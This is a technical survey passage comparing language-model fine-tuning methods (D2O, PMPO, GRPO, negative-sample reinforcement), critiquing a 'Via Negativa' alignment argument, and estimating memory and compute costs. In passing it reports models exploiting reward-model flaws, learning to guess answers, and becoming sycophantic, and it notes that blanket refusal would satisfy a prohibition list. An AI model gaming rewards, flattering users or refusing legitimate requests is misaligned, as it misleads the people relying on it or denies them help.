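The advantage of D2O over DPO on the same self-written answers is harder to interpret. D2O's answers were less harmful but also 1.29 points less helpful, and the instructions given to GPT-4 favored harmlessness. D2O also made only one pass over the training data, while DPO made three. The experiment therefore doesn't show how much of the difference comes from averaging inside the loss.

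Duan and colleagues also conclude that human negative labels matter more than human positive ones. They point out that DPO reduced harmfulness to −2.97 when it paired self-written answers with human-rejected ones, but only to −0.73 with pairs labeled by GPT-3.5. However, the preferred answers also differed, since those in the first dataset came from the moral instructions and those in the second were GPT-3.5's choices between Alpaca's samples.

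Even small values of K made the policy less harmful, but they also made it considerably less helpful. Results improved as K grew and were best at 9, although the main experiments used 11. Harmfulness fell by 4.9 points in the first quarter of training, about five times as much as with DPO. The loss also varied less from step to step, partly because each loss averaged eleven answers.

Two college students rated the answers that Alpaca, D2O, and DPO trained on all the pairs gave to 200 test prompts, without knowing which model had written each answer. They rated D2O's answers the most harmless and about as helpful as DPO's. Their ratings agreed closely, but two is a small number of raters.

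D2O's benefit varied greatly with the starting model. For Qwen2-1.5B, D2O cut harmfulness from 5.61 to −3.81, while DPO cut it only to 4.30. For Phi-3-mini, which had already been trained with DPO, harmfulness barely changed, from −14.93 to −15.13. Adding high-quality answers selected with GPT-4o's help raised D2O's helpfulness on that model from −2.16 to 0.78 and slightly reduced harmfulness.

### Does D2O use only negatives?

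D2O uses human labels only for dispreferred answers, but its training pushes up eleven answers for every one it pushes down. The moral instructions are also human guidance about what a good answer looks like. Cheng cites D2O as evidence that models can learn from dispreferred samples alone, which is true only of the human labels on answers.

When Duan and colleagues sampled answers without the instructions, harmfulness fell only from 1.36 to 1.09. This was worse than using no self-written answers at all, presumably because ordinary Alpaca answers pulled the policy back toward Alpaca. Rejecting the human-labeled negatives alone lowered harmfulness by 2.3 points and imitating the instructed answers alone lowered it by 2.8, so the two parts seem to contribute about equally. D2O, which does both, lowered it by 5.6.

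Research on DPO also suggests that positive examples largely determine where a policy ends up. *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured whether earlier updates had moved a model toward the answers it gave at the end of training. Under NPO, the negative updates did so throughout training. Under DPO, the positive updates accounted for most of this movement on prompts like those in training. The negative updates contributed only on a different set of prompts, and only late in training. D2O combines positive and negative updates as DPO does, but the paper did not test it.

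### PMPO: filtering bad answers out of the reference model

PMPO comes from a different derivation. Abdolmaleki, Piot and colleagues (2024), in *Learning from Negative Feedback, or Positive Feedback or Both*, maximize the probability that the policy's answer is good. They use expectation-maximization, a technique that alternates between computing a target distribution and training the model to match it. The target is

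π_target(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × p(good | x, y) / Z(x)

The target is the reference model with its bad answers filtered out. If each answer has an accept or reject label, training the policy to match it is the same as SFT on the accepted answers.

To learn from rejected answers, they replace p(good) with 1 − p(bad). The objective then splits into two parts, one that imitates everything the reference model writes and one that lowers the probability of its bad answers. Imitating everything the reference model writes is equivalent to minimizing KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ), so the reject-only objective to maximize is

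J_reject = −E_rejected[log π_θ(y | x)] − β KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

The KL term therefore comes from the derivation rather than being added as a safeguard. Its direction is opposite to that of the KL penalty in RLHF, and it heavily penalizes the policy for dropping answers that the reference model often gives.

Suppose the reference model gives two good answers probabilities of 0.3 and 0.2 and a bad answer 0.5. Call the policy's probabilities for them a, b and c. With β = 2, the objective is, up to a constant,

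2 × (0.3 log a + 0.2 log b + 0.5 log c) − log c = 0.6 log a + 0.4 log b

The two terms in log c cancel. The best policy never gives the bad answer and gives the good answers with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, which preserves their original proportions even though neither was labelled. With β = 3, the best policy still gives the bad answer 25% of the time. With β = 0, only −log c remains, and the method reduces to gradient ascent.

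The exact value of β is one divided by the reference model's share of bad answers, which varies from prompt to prompt. Abdolmaleki and colleagues replace it with a single constant. They also combine the two kinds of feedback:

J = α E_accepted[log π_θ(y | x)] − (1 − α) E_rejected[log π_θ(y | x)] − β KL(π_ref ‖ π_θ)

With α = 1 the policy learns only from accepted answers, and with α = 0 only from rejected ones.

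The KL term in PMPO has a similar role to D2O's self-written answers, since raising the probability of an earlier model's samples also brings the policy closer to that model. But PMPO uses much more information per answer, because at every token it compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary, not just for the sampled token. Abdolmaleki and colleagues list the need for a good estimate of the KL term as a limitation.

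### Accept-only and reject-only training on Gemma 2B

For the language experiment, Abdolmaleki and colleagues trained Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on 500,000 prompts from real chatbot conversations. The model wrote four answers to each prompt, and a reward model ranked them. The top two counted as accepted and the bottom two as rejected. Because half of the answers were rejected, the exact β for training on rejected answers alone is 2, which is the value they used.

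Training on only accepted or only rejected answers raised the reward, and training on both raised it faster. PMPO with both was competitive with DPO trained on the best and worst of the four answers. The trained models also beat the original Gemma in GPT-4's comparisons on held-out prompts. However, the version trained on both kinds of answer was the first to exploit flaws in the reward model, and its win rate under GPT-4 began to fall partway through training.

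Reject-only training was stable only when β was above 1, where the total upward pull of the KL term exceeds the downward push on the rejected answers. Accept-only training was stable at every β tested. The same pattern appeared in simulated control tasks, such as making a humanoid walk.

Reject-only PMPO also needs good answers. The KL term covers everything the reference model writes, so good answers contribute to it even without labels. If the reference model almost never gave a good answer, filtering out its bad ones would leave little to learn from.

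A robotics experiment shows that training on rejected actions is most useful when the data contains many failed attempts. The task was to stack objects with a simulated arm. Imitating all the data gave a reward of 24, and adding a loss on the accepted actions raised it only to 26. Adding a loss on the rejected actions instead raised it to 77, and using all three losses gave 93. Abdolmaleki and colleagues constructed the dataset to make this effect strong, so the gap would probably be smaller on ordinary data.

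*Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025) uses PMPO for Dreamer 4, the first agent to obtain diamonds in Minecraft after learning only from recorded play. Dreamer 4 weights good and bad actions equally and ignores how good or bad they are. It also reverses the KL term to the direction used in RLHF, to keep the policy's behavior reasonable.

PMPO's derivation assumes that the rejected answers come from the reference model, because otherwise subtracting them would not leave the good ones. D2O's rejected answers come from a fixed dataset. *Asymmetric REINFORCE for off-Policy Reinforcement Learning* gives a theoretical reason to treat the two cases differently. In its analysis, on-policy training can safely use both good and bad answers, while training on answers from another source benefits from giving more weight to the good ones.

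## Group-based reinforcement learning and training only on wrong answers

RLOO and GRPO are reinforcement learning algorithms that sample several answers to each prompt and weight each answer by how its reward compares with the others'. Developers often use GRPO to train models to reason, with a verifier that marks each answer right or wrong. This training normally uses both right and wrong answers, but on some tasks a model learns almost as much from the wrong ones alone.

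### A group in place of a value model

PPO's value model predicts how much reward to expect, and comparing the actual reward with this prediction shows whether an answer did better or worse than expected. *DeepSeekMath* (2024), which introduced GRPO, gives two reasons for removing the value model. It is typically about as large as the policy, and it is hard to train because it must be accurate at every token while the reward usually comes only at the last one.

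The average reward of K answers to the same prompt can serve as the prediction instead. RLOO, short for REINFORCE Leave-One-Out, compares each answer's reward r_i with the average of the others:

A_i = r_i − (1/(K−1)) Σ_(j≠i) r_j

GRPO subtracts the average of the whole group and divides by the group's standard deviation:

A_i = (r_i − mean(r_1, …, r_K)) / std(r_1, …, r_K)

A_i is the advantage of answer i. In its basic form, the update moves the policy in the direction

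(1/K) Σ_i A_i ∇ log π_θ(y_i | x)

where ∇ log π_θ(y_i | x) is the change in the weights that makes answer i more probable. GRPO gives every token of an answer the same advantage, and adds PPO's limit on the size of each update and a KL penalty.

Suppose one of four answers is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. RLOO subtracts the average reward of the other three answers, so the right answer's advantage is 1 − 0 = 1 and each wrong answer's is 0 − 1/3 = −0.33. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward, 0.25, and divides by the standard deviation, 0.433, so the right answer's advantage is 0.75/0.433 = 1.73 and each wrong answer's is −0.25/0.433 = −0.58.

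| Rewards | RLOO, right and wrong | Reward minus group mean | GRPO, right and wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | +1.00, −0.33 | +0.75, −0.25 | +1.73, −0.58 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | +0.67, −0.67 | +0.50, −0.50 | +1.00, −1.00 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | +0.33, −1.00 | +0.25, −0.75 | +0.58, −1.73 |
| All equal | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Lambert explains that leaving an answer out of its own baseline keeps the gradient estimate unbiased. Including it only multiplies every advantage by the same factor, here 3/4, as the middle column shows. Dividing by the standard deviation matters more because it changes how much each prompt counts.

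Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024), in *Back to Basics*, applied RLOO to preference training. They argue that PPO guards against unstable updates that are common when training starts from random weights but rare when it starts from an SFT model. PPO's limit on update size affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and removing it did no noticeable harm. On Reddit summaries and Anthropic's dialogue data, a basic form of REINFORCE that treats each token as an action had win rates 3.2% to 20.3% higher than PPO's. Treating the whole answer as a single action, as RLOO does, worked as well and was simpler. RLOO also beat PPO, DPO and RAFT, which samples several answers and imitates only the best.

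### How a group differs from a ranked list

In group-based reinforcement learning, as in a listwise loss, the push on each answer depends on all the others. For example, if four answers have equal scores and the Plackett–Luce loss stops after its first choice, it pushes the best answer up by 0.75 and each of the others down by 0.25. Subtracting the mean from rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0 gives the same values.

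The Plackett–Luce gradients stop matching GRPO's advantages as soon as training changes the scores. The gradients shrink as the best answer's score rises above the others, while the advantages depend only on the rewards. GRPO can also treat three wrong answers alike because it doesn't model the probability of a ranking, whereas the full Plackett–Luce loss requires an order for them.

GRPO also takes into account how far apart the answers' scores are. For the reward-model scores 2.0, 1.9, 1.0 and 0.0 from the PRO example, the advantages are 0.96, 0.84, −0.28 and −1.52. The two best answers have similar scores, so their advantages are similar. PL-DPO's initial weights are +0.75, +0.42, −0.08 and −1.08 for any four answers ranked in that order, whatever their scores.

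The policy writes new answers throughout training, so the groups contain few or no examples of mistakes that it rarely makes or has stopped making.

### Is GRPO a form of DPO?

With right-or-wrong rewards, GRPO's basic update simplifies to

σ × (average gradient of the right answers − average gradient of the wrong answers)

where σ is now the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Wu, Ma and colleagues (2025), in *It Takes Two*, therefore describe GRPO as DPO carried out on fresh samples. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) contains a proof that, without PPO's limit on update size, both methods average the same differences between a right and a wrong answer's gradient, using different positive weights.

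However, DPO can make a model degenerate if DPO's shrinking weight is removed. GRPO has no such weight and relies on new samples instead.

If learning depends on the contrast between right and wrong answers, two answers per prompt should be enough. The advantages are +1 and −1 when one answer is right and the other wrong, and zero otherwise. Wu, Ma and colleagues compared groups of two with groups of 16 on three small models and five mathematics benchmarks. Models trained with groups of two reached 98.1% of the average performance of those trained with groups of 16, using an eighth of the samples.

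That percentage includes the accuracy the models already had before training. A 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 rose from 65.1% on MATH-500 to 74.4% with pairs and 76.0% with groups of 16, so training with pairs produced about 85% of the gain from groups of 16. Pairs did worst relative to groups of 16 on the 30 problems of AIME 2025, where the same model's pass@32 was 46.8% with pairs and 56.4% with groups of 16.

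Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k attempts is right. Researchers usually estimate it from a larger number of attempts, n, of which c are right:

pass@k = 1 − C(n−c, k) / C(n, k), averaged over problems

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If one answer in four is right, pass@1 is 25%, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 50%, and pass@4 is 100%. A high pass@1 means the model is reliable, while a high pass@k at large k means its varied attempts include a right one.

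A plausible cause of the loss on AIME is that pairs contain both right and wrong answers less often than larger groups do. If a model solves a problem 10% of the time, 18% of pairs contain both kinds, compared with 81% of groups of 16. Wu, Ma and colleagues argue that eight pairs sampled over the course of training give at least as good a chance of finding a right answer as one group of 16. But in their main experiment, the pairs got only an eighth as many samples as the larger groups. They also tested only rewards that a program can verify.

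### Changes to GRPO since 2025

*GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) compares two widely used successors to GRPO by how they use σ. Dr. GRPO ("GRPO Done Right") doesn't divide by σ, so the factor in front of the contrast becomes σ² and prompts whose answers are mostly right or mostly wrong count for less. If one of 64 answers is right, GRPO gives the contrast a quarter of the weight it would have in an evenly split group, while Dr. GRPO gives it 6%. DAPO discards groups in which σ is zero, because they provide no training signal, and samples others to replace them. At a success rate of 5%, two thirds of groups of eight contain no right answer and would be discarded.

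It isn't settled whether dividing by σ helps. In three comparisons in *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* (2026), Dr. GRPO's average pass@k, for k from 1 to 256, was 0.5, 0.8 and 4.2 points higher than GRPO's.

The original GRPO averages the loss over each answer's tokens, so a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token that a wrong answer of 100 tokens gets. DAPO instead averages over all the tokens in the group. *GRPO is Secretly a Process Reward Model* (Sullivan and Koller, 2025) describes DAPO's averaging as the standard GRPO loss in common software packages. The paper also proves that GRPO implicitly scores intermediate steps. If several answers share an opening, its tokens receive all of those answers' advantages, which together estimate how good the opening is. The paper identifies a flaw in this scoring when some steps appear in more answers than others,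 and proposes a simple correction.

Many developers also turn off the KL penalty when they train models to reason, according to Lambert. Without it, training needs no reference model.

Several GRPO variants from 2026 are designed to keep the method from making a model's answers too similar. *F-GRPO*, which is meant to preserve rare correct solutions, raised Qwen2.5-7B's pass@1 on AMC23, a set of 40 contest problems, from 52.9% to 56.2% and its pass@32 from 77.2% to 87.2%. *Unveiling Implicit Advantage Symmetry* attributes the problem to the equal total weight that GRPO gives to right and wrong answers. In one of its comparisons, an asymmetric version raised pass@256 from 92.5% to 97.5%.

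### Negative Sample Reinforcement

Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, took this asymmetry to its limit. They gave right answers a reward of +1 and wrong ones −1, and split the resulting loss into two parts:

L = −(total probability of right answers) + (total probability of wrong answers)

Positive Sample Reinforcement (PSR) trains on the first part and Negative Sample Reinforcement (NSR) on the second. For the group with one right answer, PSR gives the answers weights of 1, 0, 0 and 0, while NSR gives them 0, −1, −1 and −1.

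In theory, PSR and NSR have equivalent objectives. Every answer is either right or wrong, so the total probabilities of right and wrong answers add up to one, and lowering the second is the same as raising the first. In RLOO's terms, PSR uses a baseline of 0 and NSR a baseline of 1, and a constant baseline doesn't change the average gradient. The training code departs somewhat from the theory, for instance by averaging over tokens.

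The main difference arises because the policy learns from a limited number of samples. A PSR update makes one right answer more probable at the expense of everything else, including right answers that the policy didn't sample. An NSR update makes one wrong answer less probable, and the alternatives that the model already favors gain most, as under NPO. Zhu and colleagues point out two further safeguards. First, the update to a token contains the factor 1 − π, where π is the token's probability, so a token with a probability of 0.99, such as an obvious grammatical word, changes very little. Second, updates on a problem stop once the policy no longer gives wrong answers to it.

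They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the 7,500 training problems of MATH, a collection of competition problems, with eight answers per problem. They then sampled 256 answers to each test problem. The table gives pass@k in percent.

| Training | MATH, k = 1 | MATH, k = 256 | AIME 2025, k = 1 | AIME 2025, k = 256 | AMC23, k = 1 | AMC23, k = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2 | 96.9 | 6.1 | 46.7 | 41.0 | 100.0 |
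| PPO | 76.6 | 96.3 | 8.5 | 43.3 | 62.0 | 97.5 |
| GRPO | 76.3 | 95.5 | 10.3 | 50.0 | 61.7 | 97.5 |
| Right answers only (PSR) | 74.1 | 91.2 | 11.6 | 43.3 | 62.6 | 92.5 |
| Wrong answers only (NSR) | 75.7 | 96.9 | 10.0 | 53.3 | 60.9 | 100.0 |
| Weighted | 76.6 | 96.7 | 10.6 | 56.7 | 62.0 | 97.5 |

On MATH, NSR raised pass@1 by 12.5 points without reinforcing right answers, compared with 13.1 points for GRPO. PSR also improved pass@1 but lowered pass@256 by 5.7 points, because the model's answers became too alike. NSR kept the policy's entropy, a measure of how varied its output is, close to that of the untrained model.

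Zhu and colleagues slightly overstate their result when they write that NSR consistently improves on the untrained model for every k up to 256. At k = 256, NSR only equals the untrained model on MATH and AMC23, and its lead over GRPO on AIME 2025 (53.3% to 50.0%) is a difference of one problem.

The weighted variant, W-REINFORCE, trains on both right and wrong answers but multiplies the reward for right ones by 0.1. On MATH, it matched PPO's pass@1 and had the best or joint best pass@k for every k up to 64. It also kept working in long runs, whereas NSR's performance declined noticeably after hundreds of steps.

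In a second experiment, Zhu and colleagues took Qwen3-4B, which can answer with or without a long chain of reasoning, and trained it in the mode without one. NSR raised its pass@1 on MATH to 94.0% and GRPO raised it to 93.9%, close to the 94.5% that the model already reached in its reasoning mode. PSR did not improve it. NSR evidently brought out an ability that the model already had.

### Other models and other tasks

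Zhu and colleagues tested only Qwen models on mathematics. Tang, Zhan and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Sample Polarity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, repeated the comparison on three models, using DAPO to train on both kinds of answer. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NSR only equaled DAPO at pass@32. On a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1, training on either kind of answer alone damaged reasoning. On Qwen3-8B-Base, NSR's reward fluctuated without steady progress and the model eventually produced garbled characters. With PSR, the same base model learned to guess answers without working them out.

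Tang and colleagues got the best validation results when right answers had half the weight of wrong ones. This supports giving wrong answers more weight, though not as much more as in W-REINFORCE, which multiplies the weight of right answers by 0.1. PMPO also benefited from using both positive and negative feedback, learning faster than with only one.

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Mirage or Method?*, changed both the task and the model. SynLogic is a set of synthetic logic puzzles. The table shows accuracy in percent.

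| Training | Qwen2.5-7B, MATH500 | Qwen2.5-7B, SynLogic | Llama-3.1-8B, MATH500 | Llama-3.1-8B, SynLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.8 | 1.5 | 32.5 | 0.8 |
| DAPO | 71.0 | 42.6 | 38.6 | 21.0 |
| Right answers only | 70.3 | 24.8 | 35.7 | 13.0 |
| Wrong answers only | 68.7 | 1.5 | 36.9 | 0.0 |

On the puzzles, training on right answers alone helped both models considerably, but training on wrong answers alone did not help. Wu, Wang and colleagues conclude that training on wrong answers alone works only when a model is already good at the task, but their table contains an exception. They class Llama as poorly matched to mathematics, yet training it on wrong answers alone raised its MATH500 score by 4.4 points, which is less than DAPO's 6.1 but more than the gain from right answers alone.

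The initial success rate may explain the results better. Before training, Llama solved a third of the MATH500 problems but fewer than 1% of the puzzles. When almost every answer is wrong, NSR lowers the probability of nearly everything the policy writes. Most of these updates cancel out on average, leaving a weak, noisy signal. PSR ignores the failures and reinforces the few correct answers.

Wrong answers also contain many correct steps. *ResRL* (2026) argues that both NSR and GRPO lower the probability of valid tokens that appear in both right and wrong answers. To avoid this, it restricts each penalty to directions in the model's internal representations that right answers don't share.

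### The Via Negativa argument

Cheng's *Via Negativa* paper puts NSR first among its evidence that alignment should center on what people reject. The paper reports no new experiments, so its argument depends on its premises and on how well they explain other researchers' results.

The first premise is that preferences depend too much on context to be fully specified. A comparison reduces accuracy, tone, length and much else to a single choice, and Cheng argues that no amount of data can restore the lost information. The choices still favor agreement with the user, because annotators sometimes prefer flattering answers to correct ones, so preference training produces sycophancy.

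A single comparison loses information, but many comparisons across different prompts can show how preferences vary with context. The InstructGPT reward model, for example, predicted new labelers' choices almost as often as labelers agreed with one another. Asking people for faults also doesn't remove the bias toward agreement, since a person can mark an unwelcome opinion as a fault.

Prohibitions, by contrast, are supposed to be discrete, independent, checkable and stable across contexts. "Paris is not the capital of Germany" has all four properties, but many rules that matter for safety do not. Cheng lists fabricated citations and private information among the things to forbid, but a novelist may want an invented citation, and a user may ask for their own address from an earlier message. Lock-picking instructions are fine for someone locked out of their own home but harmful if given to a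 burglar. Judging such cases requires knowing the context, and preferences are hard to specify for the same reason.

Cheng also argues that prohibitions are finite, so enough of them would leave only acceptable answers. A short rule such as "state nothing false" covers an endless number of errors, but applying it requires knowing what is true, and a positive rule such as "be helpful" can be just as short. A model that refuses every request also breaks none of the prohibitions Cheng lists. Developers could forbid unjustified refusals, but they would then need a positive standard for which requests deserve an answer.

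The logical argument for training only on wrong answers draws on Karl Popper's philosophy of science, in which one counterexample refutes a universal claim but no number of confirmations proves it. This asymmetry need not apply to training, because a trainer judges individual answers. For example, a program that can check a solution to an equation can confirm a right answer as conclusively as it can reject a wrong one.

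The argument's last step is that pretraining has already given the model good answers, so removing errors is enough. NSR's results on mathematics fit this well, but its results on logic puzzles count against the wider theory. NSR failed on the puzzles even though their errors are as discrete and checkable as errors in mathematics. The two tasks differed in how often the model could already find a right answer.

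NSR is also weak evidence that errors are easier to specify than good answers. A mathematics verifier typically marks an answer wrong because it differs from the known right answer, which someone had to specify first. The verifier also marks refusals wrong, so a model can't avoid errors by refusing to answer, as it could with a list of prohibitions.

The other methods Cheng cites also give limited support. D2O needed instructions describing good answers, KTO trains on good answers and by default weights losses no more than gains, and NPO was designed to make models forget what they had learned. Cheng's template for future work is Constitutional AI, Anthropic's method of having a model criticize and revise its answers according to written principles, but the revised answers are positive examples.

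Cheng makes the testable prediction that more capable models should have more "negative knowledge" and therefore give shorter, denser answers. Tang and colleagues found something close to the opposite: training only on wrong answers made responses longer, while training only on right ones made them shorter. Their models wrote long chains of reasoning, so the result may not apply to ordinary conversation.

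Cheng concedes that helpfulness may need positive feedback and proposes negative constraints mainly for safety, factual accuracy and logical consistency. This narrower proposal is more plausible. Researchers could test it by asking one group of annotators which of two answers is better and another group what is wrong with each. They could then train a copy of the same model on each set of labels and compare the two for safety and helpfulness.

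## Memory and computing cost compared

Yuan and colleagues presented RRHF as a method that loads one or two models during training, while PPO loads four. The number of models is a poor guide to memory use, because a model being trained needs about eight times as much memory as a frozen one of the same size.

### Memory for the models

Most developers train with the Adam optimizer in mixed precision, doing most of the calculations with 16-bit numbers but keeping a 32-bit copy of the weights so that small updates aren't lost to rounding. Each parameter then takes 16 bytes: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for the 32-bit copy and 8 for two running averages that Adam keeps. A frozen model takes only 2 bytes per parameter. With 7 billion parameters, a model in training takes 112 GB and a frozen one 14 GB.

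| Method | Models in training | Frozen models | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reward model, reference model | 252 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model and a KL penalty | Policy | Reward model, reference model | 140 GB |
| GRPO with a reward model, no KL penalty | Policy | Reward model | 126 GB |
| GRPO with a verifier and a KL penalty | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB |
| GRPO with a verifier, no KL penalty | Policy | None | 112 GB |
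| D2O with two reference models | Policy | Two reference models | 140 GB |
| DPO, LiPO, KTO, NPO | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB |
| RRHF, PRO, CPO | Policy | None | 112 GB |

RRHF, PRO and CPO need no more memory for models than SFT does. CPO doesn't use a reference model, although the survey by Wang and colleagues lists it as using one. D2O would in theory need 140 GB, but Duan and colleagues used one model as both references "for efficiency", which reduces this to 126 GB.

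Going from PPO to RRHF saves 140 GB of memory, 112 GB of it from dropping the value model. The reward and reference models take only 14 GB each, so DPO, which keeps the reference model, needs just 12.5% more memory than RRHF.

In on-policy training, many PPO and GRPO programs keep a separate 16-bit copy of the policy for generating answers. This adds another 14 GB, which the table leaves out. *PocketRL* (Chung and Du, 2026) includes this copy, but not the gradients, in its memory total for standard training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B. The total is 113 GiB (a gibibyte is about 7% more than a gigabyte), which is also 16 bytes for each of the model's 7.6 billion parameters.

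The table also assumes that all the models are the same size. *SPPO* (2026) describes a variant of PPO that can pair a 7-billion-parameter policy with a 1.5-billion-parameter value model, and reports lower peak memory than with a 7-billion-parameter value model. By the arithmetic above, the smaller value model would reduce PPO's total from 252 GB to 164 GB. The largest InstructGPT policy had 175 billion parameters, while its value and reward models had 6 billion each. The same calculation gives about 3,260 GB, of which the value and reward models account for only 3%, so DPO would have saved very little memory.

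### Memory for the answers

Training also needs memory for activations, the intermediate results used to compute gradients. This memory grows with the amount of text the model processes at once, so a long list of answers needs more than a pair.

Developers often use checkpointing, which keeps one vector per layer for each token and recomputes the rest when needed. In a 7-billion-parameter model with 32 layers, internal vectors of 4,096 numbers and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the stored vectors for a 1,000-token answer take 0.26 GB and the logits another 0.6 GB. A pair of answers then needs about 1.7 GB, a list of eight 6.9 GB, and D2O's twelve answers (eleven self-written and one rejected) 10.3 GB. With twelve answers, the activations take up almost as much memory as a frozen reference model, and far more without checkpointing.

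Yuan and colleagues processed only one prompt at a time on each 80 GB GPU, even though they cut texts off at 192 tokens. For a much smaller GRPO setup, *OR Else* (2026) gives planning estimates, not measurements, of about 13 GB of memory with four answers per prompt and 18–20 GB with eight.

Full-scale training can use far more memory than the table of models shows. *Exploration-Preserving Policy Optimization* (2026) reports that GRPO on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct used up to 88.9 GiB on each of eight GPUs, or 711 GiB altogether. The models should take roughly 150 GB, and activations and generation presumably take up most of the rest. Five variants of GRPO had almost the same peak memory use.

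Developers can avoid most of the extra memory for longer lists by processing the answers one at a time. The program first computes every answer's score without keeping activations. It then calculates how strongly the loss pushes each score up or down. Finally, it processes each answer again and multiplies the score's gradient by this value. Memory no longer grows with the length of the list, but every answer needs an additional forward pass. *TeleBoost* (2026) applies a similar separation to DPO for video models, where the activations are especially large. *Tulu 3* (2024) reports that running the preferred and rejected answers through the model separately also lowers DPO's peak memory.

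The implementation can affect memory use more than the training objective does. *Stochastic Pruning of the DPO Computation Graph* (2026) tested a version of DPO that randomly skips parts of the computation. Most of the memory saved in scoring the model's outputs came from better code, not from the skipping, and average accuracy fell.

### Storing the reference model's probabilities

With a fixed dataset, developers can run the reference model once, store its probabilities and remove it from memory before training starts. The developers of Tülu 3 did this to train a 70-billion-parameter model with DPO. A reference model of that size takes up to 140 GB of memory, according to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI*.

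DPO needs only one stored number per answer, the reference model's probability for that answer. For the 297,394 pairs in PKU-SafeRLHF, these numbers take up about 2.4 MB and replace a 14 GB reference model. LiPO, PL-DPO and NPO need the same information. KTO also needs the reference model's probabilities for its mismatched prompts and answers, so developers have to choose those pairings in advance.

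Storing probabilities also works with several reference models. *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) stored the probabilities from all of its reference models because running them during training would have taken too many computing resources. D2O could do the same if its reference models stay fixed and it doesn't refresh its answers. Refreshing the answers made little difference in Duan and colleagues' experiments.

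With stored probabilities, all these methods need 112 GB, the same as RRHF. The main drawback is that the reference model can't change during the run, as *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) points out.

Storing probabilities is less practical for PMPO, which compares the two models' probabilities for the whole vocabulary at every token. With a vocabulary of 150,000, a 500-token answer would require storing 75 million numbers. On-policy methods can't store reference probabilities in advance, because the answers don't exist yet.

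*SimPO* (2024) reported that dropping the reference model for an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model cut memory use by about 10% and running time by about 20% compared with an ordinary DPO implementation. The memory saving is close to the 11% implied by the table. However, according to a footnote, DPO can avoid this extra memory use by running the reference model separately.

### Adapters, sharding and smaller training state

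Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) freezes the original weights and trains small additions to them, called adapters, so only the adapters need gradients and optimizer state. For a matrix W, the model uses W + BA, where B and A are much smaller matrices. A 4,096 × 4,096 matrix has 16.8 million weights, while an adapter of rank 16 has 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072, or 0.8% as many.

Adapters with 40 million parameters in total take 0.64 GB, and the frozen 7-billion-parameter model takes 14 GB. Switching the adapters off turns the policy back into the starting model, so the same weights can serve as the reference model. DPO and RRHF then both need about 14.6 GB. PPO could fit into roughly 15.4 GB if the policy, value model and reward model were separate adapters on one shared base model.

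Adapters therefore remove most of the memory differences between the methods. They also weaken the argument that CPO saves memory, because ALMA-R's training updated only the added adapter parameters. DPO could have computed its reference probabilities with those parameters switched off, without loading a second model.

LoRA restricts how the weights can change. Chung and Du's PocketRL can change every weight, but stores the gradients and the optimizer's running averages in compressed form. It also replaces the 32-bit copy of the weights with half a byte per weight that records the rounding error, and uses the same weights for training and generation. These changes reduce the memory budget for a 7-billion-parameter model from 113 GiB to 18 GiB, though the measured peak was 22.5 GiB. The saving is more than six times the memory a reference model needs.

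The compression did not reduce accuracy in Chung and Du's tests. On six sets of mathematics problems, the compressed method averaged 43.0% and ordinary training 40.1%. They tested it only with Dr. GRPO, but the technique doesn't depend on the loss, so it may also work with ranking methods. Liu and colleagues trained LiPO with Adafactor, an optimizer that stores less than Adam, so their experiments also needed less than 16 bytes per parameter.

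Sharding splits weights, gradients and optimizer state across several chips. With eight chips, PPO's 252 GB becomes 31.5 GB per chip, DPO's 126 GB becomes 15.8 GB and RRHF's 112 GB becomes 14 GB. The total stays the same, and the chips have to exchange data constantly. Small differences in the table may not matter in practice. Not counting activations, DPO and RRHF both need at least two 80 GB GPUs, while PPO needs at least four.

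### The cost of a training pass

Computing time doesn't follow from memory. A method can hold a single model and still need a great deal of computation for every prompt.

During training, each answer needs a forward pass to compute its probability and a backward pass to compute the gradient. The backward pass takes about twice as much compute as the forward pass, so if a forward pass is one unit, each answer takes roughly three. Running a reference model adds one unit per answer. The next table applies this count to one training example, assuming answers of equal length and no checkpointing.

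| Method | Answers per example | Units | Units with stored reference probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| KTO | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| CPO | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| DPO | 2 | 8 | 6 |
| RRHF, PRO | 8 | 24 | 24 |
| LiPO | 8 | 32 | 24 |
| D2O | 12 | 48 | 36 |

KTO trains on one answer per example, but it needs extra computation because both the policy and the reference model must also score a mismatched answer to estimate the reference point.

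*ORPO* (2024) notes that dropping the reference model halves the number of forward passes, from four per pair to two. The backward passes, which take more compute, are unchanged, so the total falls by only 25%, from eight units to six. The saving in the SimPO experiment was similar, at 20%. Reported times for SFT and DPO also roughly fit the table. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) estimates that three passes over the data with LoRA on one H100 GPU take about 11 hours for SFT and 33 hours for DPO, a ratio of 3.0, compared with 2.7 in the table.

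Storing reference probabilities saves computation only if training makes more than one pass over the data. The reference model still has to process the data once beforehand, so storage doesn't reduce its work for a single pass but cuts it to a third for three passes.

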